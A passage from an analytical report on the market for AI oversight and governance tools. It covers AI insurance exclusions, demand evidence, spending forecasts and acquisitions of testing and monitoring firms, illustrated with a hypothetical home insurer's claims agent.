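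The claim became broader as people repeated it. The summary of CSIS's paper refers only to "carrier requests", while the main text explains that they came from subsidiaries of large insurers. By July, *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) gave no source for the figure and added that insurers in all 50 states had won approval. LaPorte is the marketing chief of a security software company and advises businesses to invest in security to stay insurable.

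Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings, put approvals much lower, at just over 41%, and rejections at under 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Its data covered forms filed between 1 January and 21 April, so many of the remaining 58% or so may have been waiting for a decision. If we count only approvals and rejections, regulators approved about 98%. Insuraviews' and The Information's figures can both be right if The Information counted different companies or left out pending requests.

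Neither figure shows how many businesses have lost cover. Insurers file forms so that they have the option of using them, and may then use them only for customers they consider risky. In some states an insurer can start using a form if the regulator doesn't object within a set time, so the number of approvals is also an imperfect guide. The low rejection rate suggests that regulators won't stop the exclusions from spreading, although they have rejected some for vague definitions or overly broad wording.

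### Which AI policies ask for proof

Specialist policies now cover some of the excluded risks, with limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS. Insurers differ greatly in how much they require customers to prove.

Munich Re's aiSure comes closest to insuring against a high error rate. Munich Re and the customer agree on how well an AI system should perform, and Munich Re pays if it does worse. If the home insurer were covered against an error rate above 2%, it would need a reliable count of errors to claim on the policy. The monthly sample of 500 re-examined claims described earlier would be too small to distinguish 2% from 3% with confidence, so the policy would create work for whoever re-examined a larger sample. Because Munich Re would have to pay if the count were high, it would have good reason to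 want someone other than the home insurer to do the counting.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover and has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Companies earn a certificate after outside auditors check their controls and testers try to make the agent fail. Buyers can use the certificate as evidence even if they never buy the insurance. AIUC would lose money if it insured agents that met a weak standard, so it has a reason to be strict that the factories' auditors in Gujarat lacked. It also wants many companies to pass, because each is a possible customer. Comparing losses at certified and uncertified companies would show which incentive has more influence.

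Other underwriters ask for less. Beazley asks a standard set of questions about how a company governs its AI before granting cover. The home insurer could use a governance platform or a well-kept spreadsheet to help answer them. Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, and advertises that it doesn't require invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes its policy easier to buy and gives the customer less reason to hire an auditor.

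Deployers may find cover harder to get than developers do. AXA XL's policy addition, for example, covers data poisoning and some legal violations, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, so a company that uses a service like ChatGPT doesn't qualify. An underwriter can inspect how a customer trains its own model, but a company that rents a model hasn't seen how it was trained and can't show the underwriter.

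The conditions CSIS describes concern how companies test and govern their AI, and none requires a person to approve each decision. Insuraviews expects insurers to exempt disclosed, auditable AI use from some exclusions. To qualify, a company would need an audit trail, and many would have to buy software to keep one.

Haynes Boone warns that an insurance company may also contest cover if it finds a misstatement in the application. Suppose the home insurer wrote on its application that a person reads every refusal, and its logs later showed 300 refusals that nobody had opened. Its own insurer could then contest its cover, and it could lose that cover just when it needed it. Checking the statement against the logs before signing the form would cost much less.

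### Whether records help or hurt the company that keeps them

Those 300 unopened refusals illustrate a common argument against keeping detailed records, that opponents can use them as evidence, and the risk is real. In Mobley, Lin told the parties to agree on when Workday would produce its list of customers that had switched on the HiredScore features. An employer that had kept careful notes on a biased setting might have to hand them over.

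Whether records save a company money in lawsuits depends on how often it was at fault. Suppose the home insurer faces ten lawsuits, each worth $50,000, and loses half of them when nobody can establish what happened, costing it $250,000. With complete records, it loses only the cases in which it was at fault. It pays $150,000 if it was at fault in three, which is $100,000 less than without records, but $350,000 if it was at fault in seven, which is $100,000 more.

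Voluntary record-keeping therefore appeals most to companies that expect the records to clear them. A rule that counts missing evidence against a company gives the others a reason to keep records too. If the home insurer lost all ten cases for lack of records, it would pay $500,000. Keeping records would save it $150,000 even if it was at fault in seven. The Product Liability Directive moves toward such a rule for the harms it covers, and American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that a company with good records finds and fixes before anyone sues.

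Workday's bias tests suggest that a company worried about lawsuits can also have its lawyers commission a test, which may let it keep the results confidential. This favours law firms and the experts they hire over software that stores every test result automatically. It may lead to more testing, but rejected applicants, the public and even buyers of the tested software can't learn from the results.

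### Whether liability leads companies to buy

In theory, lawsuits, contracts and insurance give companies clear incentives to buy AI oversight tools, but there is little direct evidence that they increase purchases. Law firms advise clients to test their systems and keep records, although their advice doesn't show what companies buy. The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. More than 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But a company might well buy insurance instead of checking more closely, so this interest may not extend to oversight tools.

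Other kinds of insurance have a mixed record of improving safety. CSIS argues that underwriters have often raised safety standards, and gives the example of fire insurers, who founded the association that writes many American fire codes. But it also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, asked shallow questions, and often didn't enforce their own requirements. CSIS blames this on a lack of good ways to verify what customers did, and recommends licensing independent organisations to check AI systems. AI insurance could fail in the same way if underwriters compete by promising fewer audits.

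Researchers could use Connecticut's new law to measure the effect by comparing what employers there spend on testing and records before and after October 2026 with what similar employers in neighbouring states spend. They would have to ask about staff time as well as software, because an employer that fears a lawsuit can assign its own staff to the work instead of buying tools.

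## How strong is the demand?

Companies clearly pay for software that traces and tests their AI systems, but it is much harder to tell how much they pay to hold anyone to account. Few suppliers publish their sales, so most of the numbers come from forecasts, surveys and funding announcements. If the home insurer were considering a governance platform, each kind of evidence would show something different about its demand.

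| Evidence, strongest first | What has happened | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and renewals | The insurer paid for the platform, then paid again a year later | Whether it wanted oversight or something else the platform does |
| Customer counts | The insurer opened an account | Whether it pays, and how much |
| Surveys of use | A manager told a researcher that the insurer uses such software | What the manager meant by "use" |
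| Stated intentions | A manager said the insurer plans to buy | Whether it will find the money |
| Forecasts | An analyst expects insurers to buy | Whether the analyst's assumptions are right |
| Venture funding | An investor bought shares in the supplier | Whether customers will do what the investor expects |

Renewals are the best evidence of demand because a company that has used a product for a year knows what it is paying for. But a renewal by an insurer doesn't show that the insurer now makes fewer wrong decisions.

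### What suppliers have sold

Vanta, which sells security and compliance software, has published one of the largest revenue figures. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Vanta's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $300 million after tripling in two years. Fortune linked the growth to employees who sign up for AI tools without their security team's knowledge. But Vanta's products cover security in general, so the total would include revenue from customers that only want to prove they store passwords safely.

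The figures for specialists are much smaller or missing. In July 2025 the news site TechCrunch put the recurring revenue of LangChain, which makes LangSmith, at $12 million to $16 million. In October a LangChain spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that this was "low for where we are today", but gave no other number. LangChain has since raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion (Dina, 2026). It still hasn't disclosed its revenue or how many customers it keeps, according to Nexithon Technologies (2026).

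LangChain publishes measures of use instead. More than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, according to EconoTimes' *LangChain Secures $300 Million Series C at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many pay. LangChain said in October 2025 that monthly traces had grown twelvefold in a year. Some of that growth could come from existing customers using their agents more. If the insurer's agent went from 1,000 claims a month to 12,000, its traces would grow twelvefold without LangChain gaining a customer.

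Orrick's *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026) reports that Langfuse had more than 2,000 paying customers when a database company bought it in January 2026. Orrick, the law firm that represented Langfuse in the sale, also says that 63 of the Fortune 500 used the product. Paying customers are better evidence of demand than users, but their number doesn't show how much they spend. Two thousand customers would bring in $1.2 million a year at $50 a month each, or $120 million at $5,000 a month each.

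Credo AI's governance platform is closer to accountability than either of these products. In a 2024 press release on Business Wire, Credo AI said its revenue had tripled that year, without giving the amount. GetLatka's *Credo AI revenue & funding* says the company has never published its revenue, and estimates that it rose from $3.2 million in December 2023 to $3.7 million in October 2024, an increase of about 16%, which is far less than a tripling. Outside estimates of private companies' revenue can be badly wrong, so neither number is firm evidence.

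WhiteMatter, which sells software for governing AI agents, comes closest to reporting a renewal figure. It says that it lost no customers and that its revenue grew fivefold in six months (Bacudo, 2026, *WhiteMatter raises USD $20 million to govern AI agents*). But it also says it tripled its customer count this year. If so, about two-thirds of its customers have been with it for less than a year, and any of those on annual contracts haven't yet had to decide whether to renew.

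### Debugging, cost control and accountability

Even complete sales figures wouldn't show why customers bought. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that LangSmith records each step an agent takes, looks for technical faults in those records, ranks the faults by severity and writes code to fix them. LangGraph, one of LangChain's free tools, has the feature that makes an agent wait for a person's approval. An insurer could therefore add a review checkpoint without paying LangChain, then subscribe to LangSmith to find out why its agent keeps crashing, and LangChain's revenue would reflect only the insurer's demand for debugging.

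TBPN Digest's *LangChain raises $125M at $1.25B valuation* (2025), a summary of an interview with LangChain's chief executive, similarly reports that users of the free tools start paying for testing and debugging first, and for running and managing agents later. It also reports that business customers named reliability as their main concern twice as often as cost or speed. Reliability overlaps with oversight, since an agent that misreads fewer policies also treats customers better. But a company can want a reliable agent without wanting outsiders to see the agent's mistakes.

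Cost is another motive. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the 1,719 people surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The market research firm Gartner (2026) says that AI budgets face closer scrutiny, which favours suppliers that build evaluation, clear costs and usage tracking into their products. A gateway bought to cap spending also keeps a copy of every model call, so the insurer might get part of an audit trail while trying to cut its bill.

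Some buyers of governance software mainly want to do their existing paperwork faster. LogicGate, which sells such software, says one customer expects to cut the time it spends on assessments by 75%, or about 1,200 hours a year (Blake, 2026, *Disseqt AI Raises $8M for Enterprise AI Agent Control*). At $40 an hour, the customer would save $48,000 a year even if its assessments found the same problems.

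The way a customer sets up the software would be better evidence of its motive than the purchase itself. For debugging, the insurer could record one claim in 20 and delete the traces after two weeks. This would give its engineers about 500 runs a month, enough to find common faults. But this setup would have had only a 5% chance of recording the £900 carpet claim, and any trace would have been deleted long before the employee noticed the payment two months later. To answer for individual decisions, the insurer would need to record all 10,000 claims each month and keep the records for years. Suppliers could help separate the two kinds of demand by publishing how many of their customers keep complete records for that long.

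### How many organisations say they check AI

Surveys suggest that many organisations have some oversight, but seldom show whether those organisations bought anything to provide it. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of organisations reviewed everything their generative AI produced before using it, according to a summary by State of AI. A similar share reviewed 20% or less of the output. Professional services firms were especially likely to review everything, perhaps because their clients can sue them over mistakes.

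An organisation may need only its employees' time to review everything. If the insurer used AI only to draft letters and its staff read each one before sending it, the insurer would be among the 27% that review everything. Reading all 10,000 claims decisions would be a much larger task. McKinsey's 2026 survey suggests that more companies will face a task like this, as 40% of respondents from large companies said they used agents at scale in at least part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier.

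*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a 2026 poll of people who audit and secure computer systems, run by ISACA, their professional association. In the poll, 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% said it had no active policy. The increase suggests that organisations are giving AI more attention, although writing a policy doesn't require any software.

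In the same poll, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to stop one after a security incident. Some of those organisations may have a good process that the respondent hadn't heard of, but it is still a bad sign that people who work in audit, security and privacy didn't know. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI audit and risk, so it benefits from evidence of a skills gap.

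Looser questions can produce higher figures. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) says that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, rising to more than 85% among those already using AI. "Working on" could mean anything from keeping a full register of AI systems to holding a single committee meeting. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people from 45 countries answered the survey in spring 2024. People who respond to a privacy association's survey on governance probably work at organisations that take the subject more seriously than most.

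In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025, those with a governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance, according to *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). But organisations that already had good staff and interested managers may also have been the ones that bought platforms. Effective governance also doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions. To find out whether the platform itself made a difference, Gartner would need to compare similar organisations before and after some of them bought one.

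The evidence of demand is weakest for human review services. HR Dive reports on a 2026 survey by Connext Global, an outsourcing company, in which 17% of American adults considered workplace AI reliable without human oversight. Another 35% thought it needed light review, and 35% dedicated oversight. Nearly two-thirds expected human review to increase. These are opinions about AI at work, mostly from people who don't decide what their employers buy.

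None of these survey results shows how much organisations pay outside reviewers. The total revenue of companies such as Toloka wouldn't show this either, because they also supply people who help AI developers train and test models. The useful figures would be how many hours of review deployers buy to check the outputs of systems already in use, and how many of those deployers buy more later. Weak demand might explain why Google and Amazon closed their review services, but customers may equally have preferred to use their own staff or other vendors.

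### Britain's estimate of unmet demand

DSIT's 2024 study of AI assurance in Britain estimated that buyers could be spending between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they were. The study also included a separate online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, so the estimate isn't a total of what they said they would spend.

The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimate for DSIT by comparing suppliers' current turnover with what buyers might spend. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* says that interviewees thought supply lagged behind possible demand. DSIT's main text gives the gap between the two amounts, but not the amounts themselves. Adding DSIT's £1.01 billion figure for the market's size to the gap wouldn't give possible demand, because that figure is value added, which excludes what suppliers spend on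 goods and services from other companies. The top of the estimate's range is nearly five times the bottom, which suggests that the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

Possible demand can also be much larger than what buyers are willing to pay. Suppose 1,000 companies could use an audit that costs £20,000, so possible demand is £20 million. If 200 already buy one, suppliers earn £4 million and the gap is £16 million. But perhaps only 100 of the other companies would pay £20,000 if they knew the benefits. Better information would then add £2 million in sales, and closing the remaining £14 million gap would require lower prices, a subsidy or a legal requirement.

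DSIT mainly blames low demand on a lack of understanding, and its survey offers some support for this. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Almost all (98%) were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

However, some companies would fully understand an audit and still not want one. The insurer, for example, has little reason to pay for an audit that would mainly help customers it had wrongly refused. Economists call a benefit to people outside a transaction a positive externality, and Frontier Economics lists it among four barriers that hold back the market. The others are unequal information, uncertainty about AI, and companies' failure to coordinate. An information campaign would help with unequal information but wouldn't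 give the insurer a reason to pay for its customers' benefit.

DSIT also says that most users of AI assurance want to protect their reputation, based on its economic analysis rather than a count of the 1,347 business leaders' answers. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reports that many assurance suppliers named reputation in interviews as their customers' main reason for buying. Suppliers hear these reasons from their customers and have no such information from companies that decided not to buy.

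Protecting a company's reputation is a plausible motive for buying AI assurance. Britain had few rules that specifically required it, and business leaders told DSIT's researchers that they worried most about physical, economic and psychological harm, which can lead to bad publicity. Members of the public said they judged technology partly by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A company that wants to protect its name therefore has more reason to buy a certificate that customers will recognise than to pay for a careful search for mistakes that newspapers are unlikely to report, such as 100 wrongful refusals a month among customers who don't know one another.

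Suppliers told the DRCF in 2024 that regulation, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring software, was becoming a more important reason for customers to buy. The following year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, expected regulation to matter less as governments turned against new rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. It expected reputation and customer trust to drive demand instead. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's main duties, so the prediction about regulation looks sound for now.

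DSIT's forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 deserves even more caution. It assumes the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, which would mean about 18% a year for 11 years. A new market can grow quickly for five years simply because it started from almost nothing.

### What Gartner's forecasts count

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $492 million on AI governance that year and more than $1 billion by 2030. Its announcement is about governance platforms, but Gartner doesn't specify whether the $492 million also includes consultants or staff. Gartner also predicts that regulation will drive $1 billion in "total compliance spend" by 2030, which sounds like a broader category with the same total.

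In August, Gartner (2026) published a forecast for products that secure AI, which lists AI governance platforms separately. Its figure for these platforms is 44% lower than the February figure for 2026. Blake cites an estimate from the market research firm Mordor Intelligence that is much higher than both.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February | AI governance | $492 million | Over $1 billion by 2030 |
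| Gartner, August | AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million in 2027 |
| Mordor Intelligence | AI governance platforms | About $800 million | $2.38 billion in 2031 |

The simplest explanation for the difference between Gartner's two figures is that the August one covers less, but Gartner may also have revised its estimate, and the August announcement doesn't mention the earlier number. The earlier forecast, from $492 million to $1 billion in four years, implies growth of about 19% a year, while the August forecast is for spending to rise 68% in 2027 alone. If that pace continued, spending on platforms would pass $1 billion in 2029, so both forecasts could still be right about 2030.

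Under the August forecast, organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, including $251 million on gateways, which can also provide records for oversight. Almost $1.4 billion, nearly half the total, is listed as "other", with no explanation in the announcement. Vanta's recurring revenue alone is more than the $275 million for governance platforms, so Gartner must be leaving at least part of that revenue out of the governance figure. A company that uses Vanta to keep its AI records may therefore be buying oversight that Gartner counts elsewhere.

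Gartner expects organisations to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. The February figure for governance is 0.8% of that, and the August figure is 0.4%. Gartner expects spending on models and platforms to grow by 63% between 2025 and 2026, and spending on governance platforms to grow by 77%. On these numbers, buyers are spending slightly more on governance per dollar of AI spending than in 2025, but still very little.

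These percentages are a poor measure of how much organisations pay for oversight, because much of that spending isn't recorded as a purchase of governance software. Suppose the insurer pays $60,000 a year for its AI model, $7,200 for forty Agent 365 licences and $240,000 for its own handlers to review claims. It spends about four times as much on oversight as on the model. But the handlers' wages aren't a software purchase, and the licences may count as part of a larger Microsoft package. A forecast of governance platform sales might therefore include none of the insurer's oversight spending.

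Companies also build their own tools. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The question covered all kinds of software, so the result doesn't show how many organisations built oversight tools such as logs or approval screens. But it suggests that use of these tools could grow even if sales stay flat.

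About $36 billion of the $64 billion is for platforms on which companies develop AI. These often have monitoring and testing built in, so the total probably already includes some spending on oversight. It may leave out AI that comes inside other business software, which governance platforms also cover. Despite these problems, the low percentage indicates that specialist governance software is a very small business compared with the AI it is meant to govern.

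### What investors expect

Investors are putting money into AI governance faster than customers are, at least by Gartner's August estimate. Blake reports that AI governance companies raised about $410 million in 15 deals between 2 September and 10 November 2026, more than the $275 million that Gartner expects customers to spend on governance platforms in the whole year. The $410 million doesn't include LangChain's $300 million or the $8 million that Disseqt, an Irish company that tests and monitors agents, raised later in November. Blake's and Gartner's totals may cover different companies, so the comparison is rough.

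Investors value a company mostly on the customers they expect it to have in the future. In October 2025 they valued LangChain at $1.25 billion, which was between 78 and 104 times the recurring revenue that TechCrunch had reported in July. LangChain said its revenue had grown by then, which would make the multiple lower, but even with $50 million in revenue it would have been 25. Investors can reasonably pay that much for a company that may become very large, though they can also lose most of their money.

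Funding can make current demand look stronger than it is. LangChain plans to nearly double its staff to 850 by the end of 2027, according to Deutscher, and some of the new employees will work in sales and marketing. A supplier with $300 million in the bank can also give away accounts or charge less than its service costs to provide. Customers gained this way might leave if they had to pay full price, so only renewals at that price would show how much they valued the product.

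## Will developers and large platforms displace independent suppliers?

A specialist firm that gives its product away has to start charging before its investors' money runs out. An AI developer or platform company may never need to charge separately for oversight tools, because it earns its money from the model or the business software. Larger companies have also bought several well-known specialists since 2025. If the home insurer chooses an independent tool, it has to consider who might own that tool in two years and whether it could still access its records.

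### What built-in tools do better

A platform company can add a review checkpoint without connecting anything new to the insurer's systems. An outside product can also hold back a payment if the agent's calls pass through it. Splunk, a monitoring business owned by Cisco, advertises software that can apply guardrails to all of an agent's traffic in real time. But an outside product would give the insurer one more system that could fail, and the insurer would have to decide whether payments should stop or go out unchecked when it did.

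Developers can also repair the model itself. Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, agreed to join OpenAI. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they would build its technology into the "model and infrastructure layers". If a test showed that a model obeyed instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, OpenAI could retrain the model. An outside firm could only warn the insurer or try to block such letters.

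Built-in tools also save the insurer from having to negotiate another contract or let another company see its customers' claims. Many buyers want fewer separate systems. TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* cites a survey of 400 IT professionals and software developers, in which 49% rated it important to monitor AI on the same platform as their other software. Only basic monitoring of things like accuracy and cost scored higher, at 53%. But that platform may well come from a monitoring company such as Dynatrace or Splunk, so the result doesn't necessarily favour AI developers.

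### What independent tools do better

An independent supplier is better placed than the model's developer to tell the insurer that it has chosen the wrong model. Suppose the insurer tests its current model and two rivals on the same 2,000 old claims. The current model makes 40 errors, and the rivals make 24 and 44. Switching to the first rival could cut the insurer's monthly errors from 200 to about 120. The current developer would lose a customer by pointing this out, while a supplier with no model of its own gets paid whichever model the insurer uses.

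Built-in tools can compare models too. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains how customers could use its testing service, Evals, on other developers' models. But OpenAI has an interest in the result. A developer could favour its own model without falsifying anything, by choosing test cases that suit it or taking longer to support a rival's new release.

Independent tools can also let a company oversee all its agents in one place. Nearly all widely used agents rely on three families of models, so a small supplier can cover most of the market with a few connections. But an independent supplier still has an incentive to please the insurer, and the manager who renews the contract may not want to read about wrongful refusals.

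### One model or three

The insurer uses one developer's model. A larger competitor uses models from three developers, for claims, letters and fraud checks. The table compares the two companies' annual costs under invented prices, assuming each developer includes its own oversight tools at no extra charge.

| Annual cost | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to run each developer's tools | $10,000 | $30,000 |
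| Combining the developers' records | $0 | $25,000 |
| **Built-in tools, total** | **$10,000** | **$55,000** |
| Independent supplier's subscription | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff time to run the independent tool | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Maintaining a connection to each model | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| **Independent tool, total** | **$42,000** | **$46,000** |

The insurer saves $32,000 by using the built-in tools it already has, while its competitor saves $9,000 by buying an independent tool. The competitor's result depends mostly on the cost of combining records. If that cost fell below $16,000, built-in tools would be cheaper for the competitor as well.

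A platform company that covers several developers' agents could undercut both options. Forty licences for Microsoft's Agent 365 cost $7,200 a year, so the competitor would pay $17,200 including $10,000 of staff time. This would be a bargain if Agent 365 recorded enough about all three agents, but it covers other companies' products unevenly. If that coverage improves, Microsoft could threaten independent suppliers more than any single AI developer does, because it would offer their main advantage at a lower price.

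### How bundling works

Bundling, or selling several products together for one price, can give a buyer good reason to choose the worse tool. Say the insurer values its built-in monitoring at $20,000 a year and a better independent product at $35,000. It already has the built-in tool, so switching would gain it only $15,000 in value. An independent supplier that charged $30,000 would lose the sale, even though the insurer values the product at more than its price. The insurer pays for the built-in tool as part of the package and can't get that money back by not using it.

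Bundling can also work in the other direction, with an oversight tool bringing in customers for a more expensive product. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing and monitoring AI models. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* quotes CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, as saying that Weights & Biases customers had brought in "hundreds of millions" in cloud contracts in the second half of the year. Some of those customers might have rented from CoreWeave anyway, but a company that earns this much from a tool's users can afford to charge less for the tool than a specialist that sells nothing else.

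### What it costs to leave

Built-in tools can also disappear, even when the company that makes them is thriving, leaving customers with the costs of switching. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close Evals, its testing service. Customers were to lose the ability to change their existing tests on 31 October, and the service was to shut down on 30 November.

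OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo in its guide for departing customers and explains how to recreate each test there by hand. Customers have to copy their prompts, test cases and scoring rules, then check that the new scores make sense. OpenAI warns that some scores may differ between the two systems, and advises anyone who uses a language model as a grader to check the new version before relying on it. A user named cboisen couldn't find a button for exporting tests to Promptfoo and asked about one on OpenAI's forum (*Deprecation notice*).

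If the insurer had twelve scoring rules and each took four hours to rebuild and check, the move would take 48 hours. Being unable to compare old and new results might be worse. Suppose the agent scored 94 in Evals in October and 91 in Promptfoo in December. The agent might have got worse, or Promptfoo's scoring might be stricter. The insurer could find out by running the same version of the agent through both systems, but only while Evals was still available.

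### Relying on a developer's records

An independent tool often gets some of its data from the developer, so it can inherit the developer's mistakes. In November 2025, OpenAI made a configuration error while reorganising its software and stopped recording some administrative events on its platform for programmers, including the creation of API keys and the addition of users. OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events, and a separate fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It discovered the problem in February 2026, after a customer reported it.

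OpenAI fixed the error less than two and a half hours after opening an incident, which no outside supplier could have done. But it couldn't recover who had carried out the missing actions. An insurer investigating a suspicious API key might learn when the key was created but not who created it. An independent product that copied OpenAI's log would have had the same gap. OpenAI now suggests that affected customers also check their own records of staff identities and system changes, which is good advice for any customer.

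A developer can also change what it exports or charge outsiders more for access. The insurer could reduce this risk by collecting traces from its own software or through a gateway. If it has the bargaining power, it could also require the export of records in its contract.

### Four reasons the market may not correct itself

The four barriers that Frontier Economics found in the British market for AI assurance hold back all kinds of supplier, but some probably hurt small independent firms most.

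Unequal information means suppliers know more about the quality of their tools than buyers do. If half the monitoring products on sale were worth $40,000 to an insurer and half were worth $10,000, but the insurer couldn't tell them apart, it would pay at most the average, $25,000. A supplier that needs $30,000 to make a good product would go out of business, leaving a larger share of bad ones. Familiar brands have an advantage because a buyer who can't judge the product may judge the company instead. Accreditation, which Frontier Economics lists among five areas for policy, could help a good but unknown firm prove itself.

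A worthwhile check may have no buyer if much of its benefit goes to others. A test that costs $50,000 might reveal a fault that costs each of 100 insurers $2,000 a year. No single insurer would buy the test, although together they would save $200,000 a year. A supplier that served all 100 could run it once and charge each of them $500. This favours suppliers with many customers, whether or not they are independent. Sharing the cost doesn't help the people whose claims the insurers wrongly refuse. Incentives for buyers, another of the five policy areas, could partly address that problem.

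Uncertainty makes buyers reluctant to commit. OpenAI usually promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. It plans to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its platform for programmers on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after release. An insurer that expects to change models this often has good reason to want a tool that works with any model. But it may put off buying and use the free tool in the meantime.

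A coordination failure occurs when everyone would gain from a common approach but nobody gains from going first. If all developers exported traces in the same format, insurers could switch suppliers easily. A developer that adopted the format alone would mainly make it easier for its own customers to leave. Frontier Economics suggests encouraging groups of companies to work together, and a group of buyers could demand a common format from every developer at once.

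### Who has been buying the specialists

All the deals below involved firms that made tools for testing, monitoring or recording AI systems. In the Humanloop deal, the buyer hired the staff but did not acquire the company.

| Firm | Buyer | Date | Price | Buyer's main business | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | Completed 5 May 2025 | Not in the completion announcement | Computing power for AI | Combine computing power with tools for developers |
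| Humanloop (staff only) | Anthropic | August 2025 | Not applicable | AI models | Gain expertise in AI safety and tools |
| Neptune | OpenAI | Announced December 2025 | Undisclosed | AI models | Improve OpenAI's own research tools |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse | January 2026 | Not announced with the deal | Databases | Combine trace software with a fast database |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Agreed 9 March 2026, since completed | Undisclosed | AI models | Add security testing and records to Frontier |
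| Galileo | Cisco | Agreed April 2026, since completed | Undisclosed | Networking, security and monitoring | Cover every stage of an agent's development |
| Arize | Dynatrace | Agreed 13 August 2026, completed by early October | $915 million | Software monitoring | Link the testing of AI with the monitoring of other software |

The price of Arize suggests that large companies take this market seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that companies will pay to be held accountable. Dynatrace (2026) agreed to pay about $815 million in cash, with the rest in shares for Arize employees. The total is almost twice Gartner's February forecast for all spending on AI governance in 2026, and more than three times its lower August forecast for governance platforms alone. However, Arize sells observability software, which helps engineers make agents work, and Dynatrace expects the market for that software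 to exceed $10 billion by 2030.

### Why the type of buyer matters

When an AI developer buys a testing firm, it gains control of a tool that can make its own products look bad. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, whose software tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Most of the other companies compete with OpenAI, so there is a conflict of interest even when a customer tests a rival's model. OpenAI might benefit from a bad result.

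Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis for investors, argues that companies using several developers' models may prefer a supplier outside OpenAI now that OpenAI has acquired Promptfoo, although Promptfoo still works with other developers' models. This is a prediction, but the concern is reasonable. A buyer could use Promptfoo to look for weaknesses in its agent and hire another supplier to help choose between models, since OpenAI has much less to gain from distorting the search for weaknesses than from distorting the choice of model.

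ClickHouse has less reason to favour a particular model. It sells databases, which can store an agent's traces whether the agent runs on GPT or Claude. Langfuse already used ClickHouse's database before the sale, and its chief executive, Marc Klingen, told Orrick that observability is "fundamentally a data problem". ClickHouse benefits when customers store more data with it. The insurer might therefore find it easy to change models but expensive to move its traces.

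Cisco and Dynatrace are in a similar position. When Cisco announced its purchase of Galileo, it promised customers a single platform for everything from choosing a model to monitoring the finished agent. Dynatrace says it will connect agents' work to customer and business outcomes. That could help the insurer discover, for example, that a new version of its agent had led to more complaints. But the more systems the insurer connected, the harder it would be to leave Dynatrace.

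CoreWeave is harder to classify because it doesn't compete with the leading AI developers, but says nine of the ten leading model providers use its services. A tool it owns might therefore embarrass some of its biggest customers. CoreWeave (2025) promised that Weights & Biases customers could continue to choose any model and any supplier of computing power.

### What happened to the products

Two of the three deals with AI developers ended with the product closing. Humanloop (2025) told customers in a notice dated 13 August that its platform would close on 8 September, and that their data would then be permanently inaccessible. Humanloop said the closure followed an acquisition, but City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reported that Anthropic said it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. The article also reported that Humanloop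 had warned customers in July. Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, calls the deal an "acqui-hire", a deal to hire a company's staff.

Humanloop's customers included financial services firms and healthcare providers, which may need old records for years. If the insurer had kept its only traces there, it would have had just weeks to download them. Humanloop offered an export guide and refunds, but a refund wouldn't help much if a customer later disputed a refused claim.

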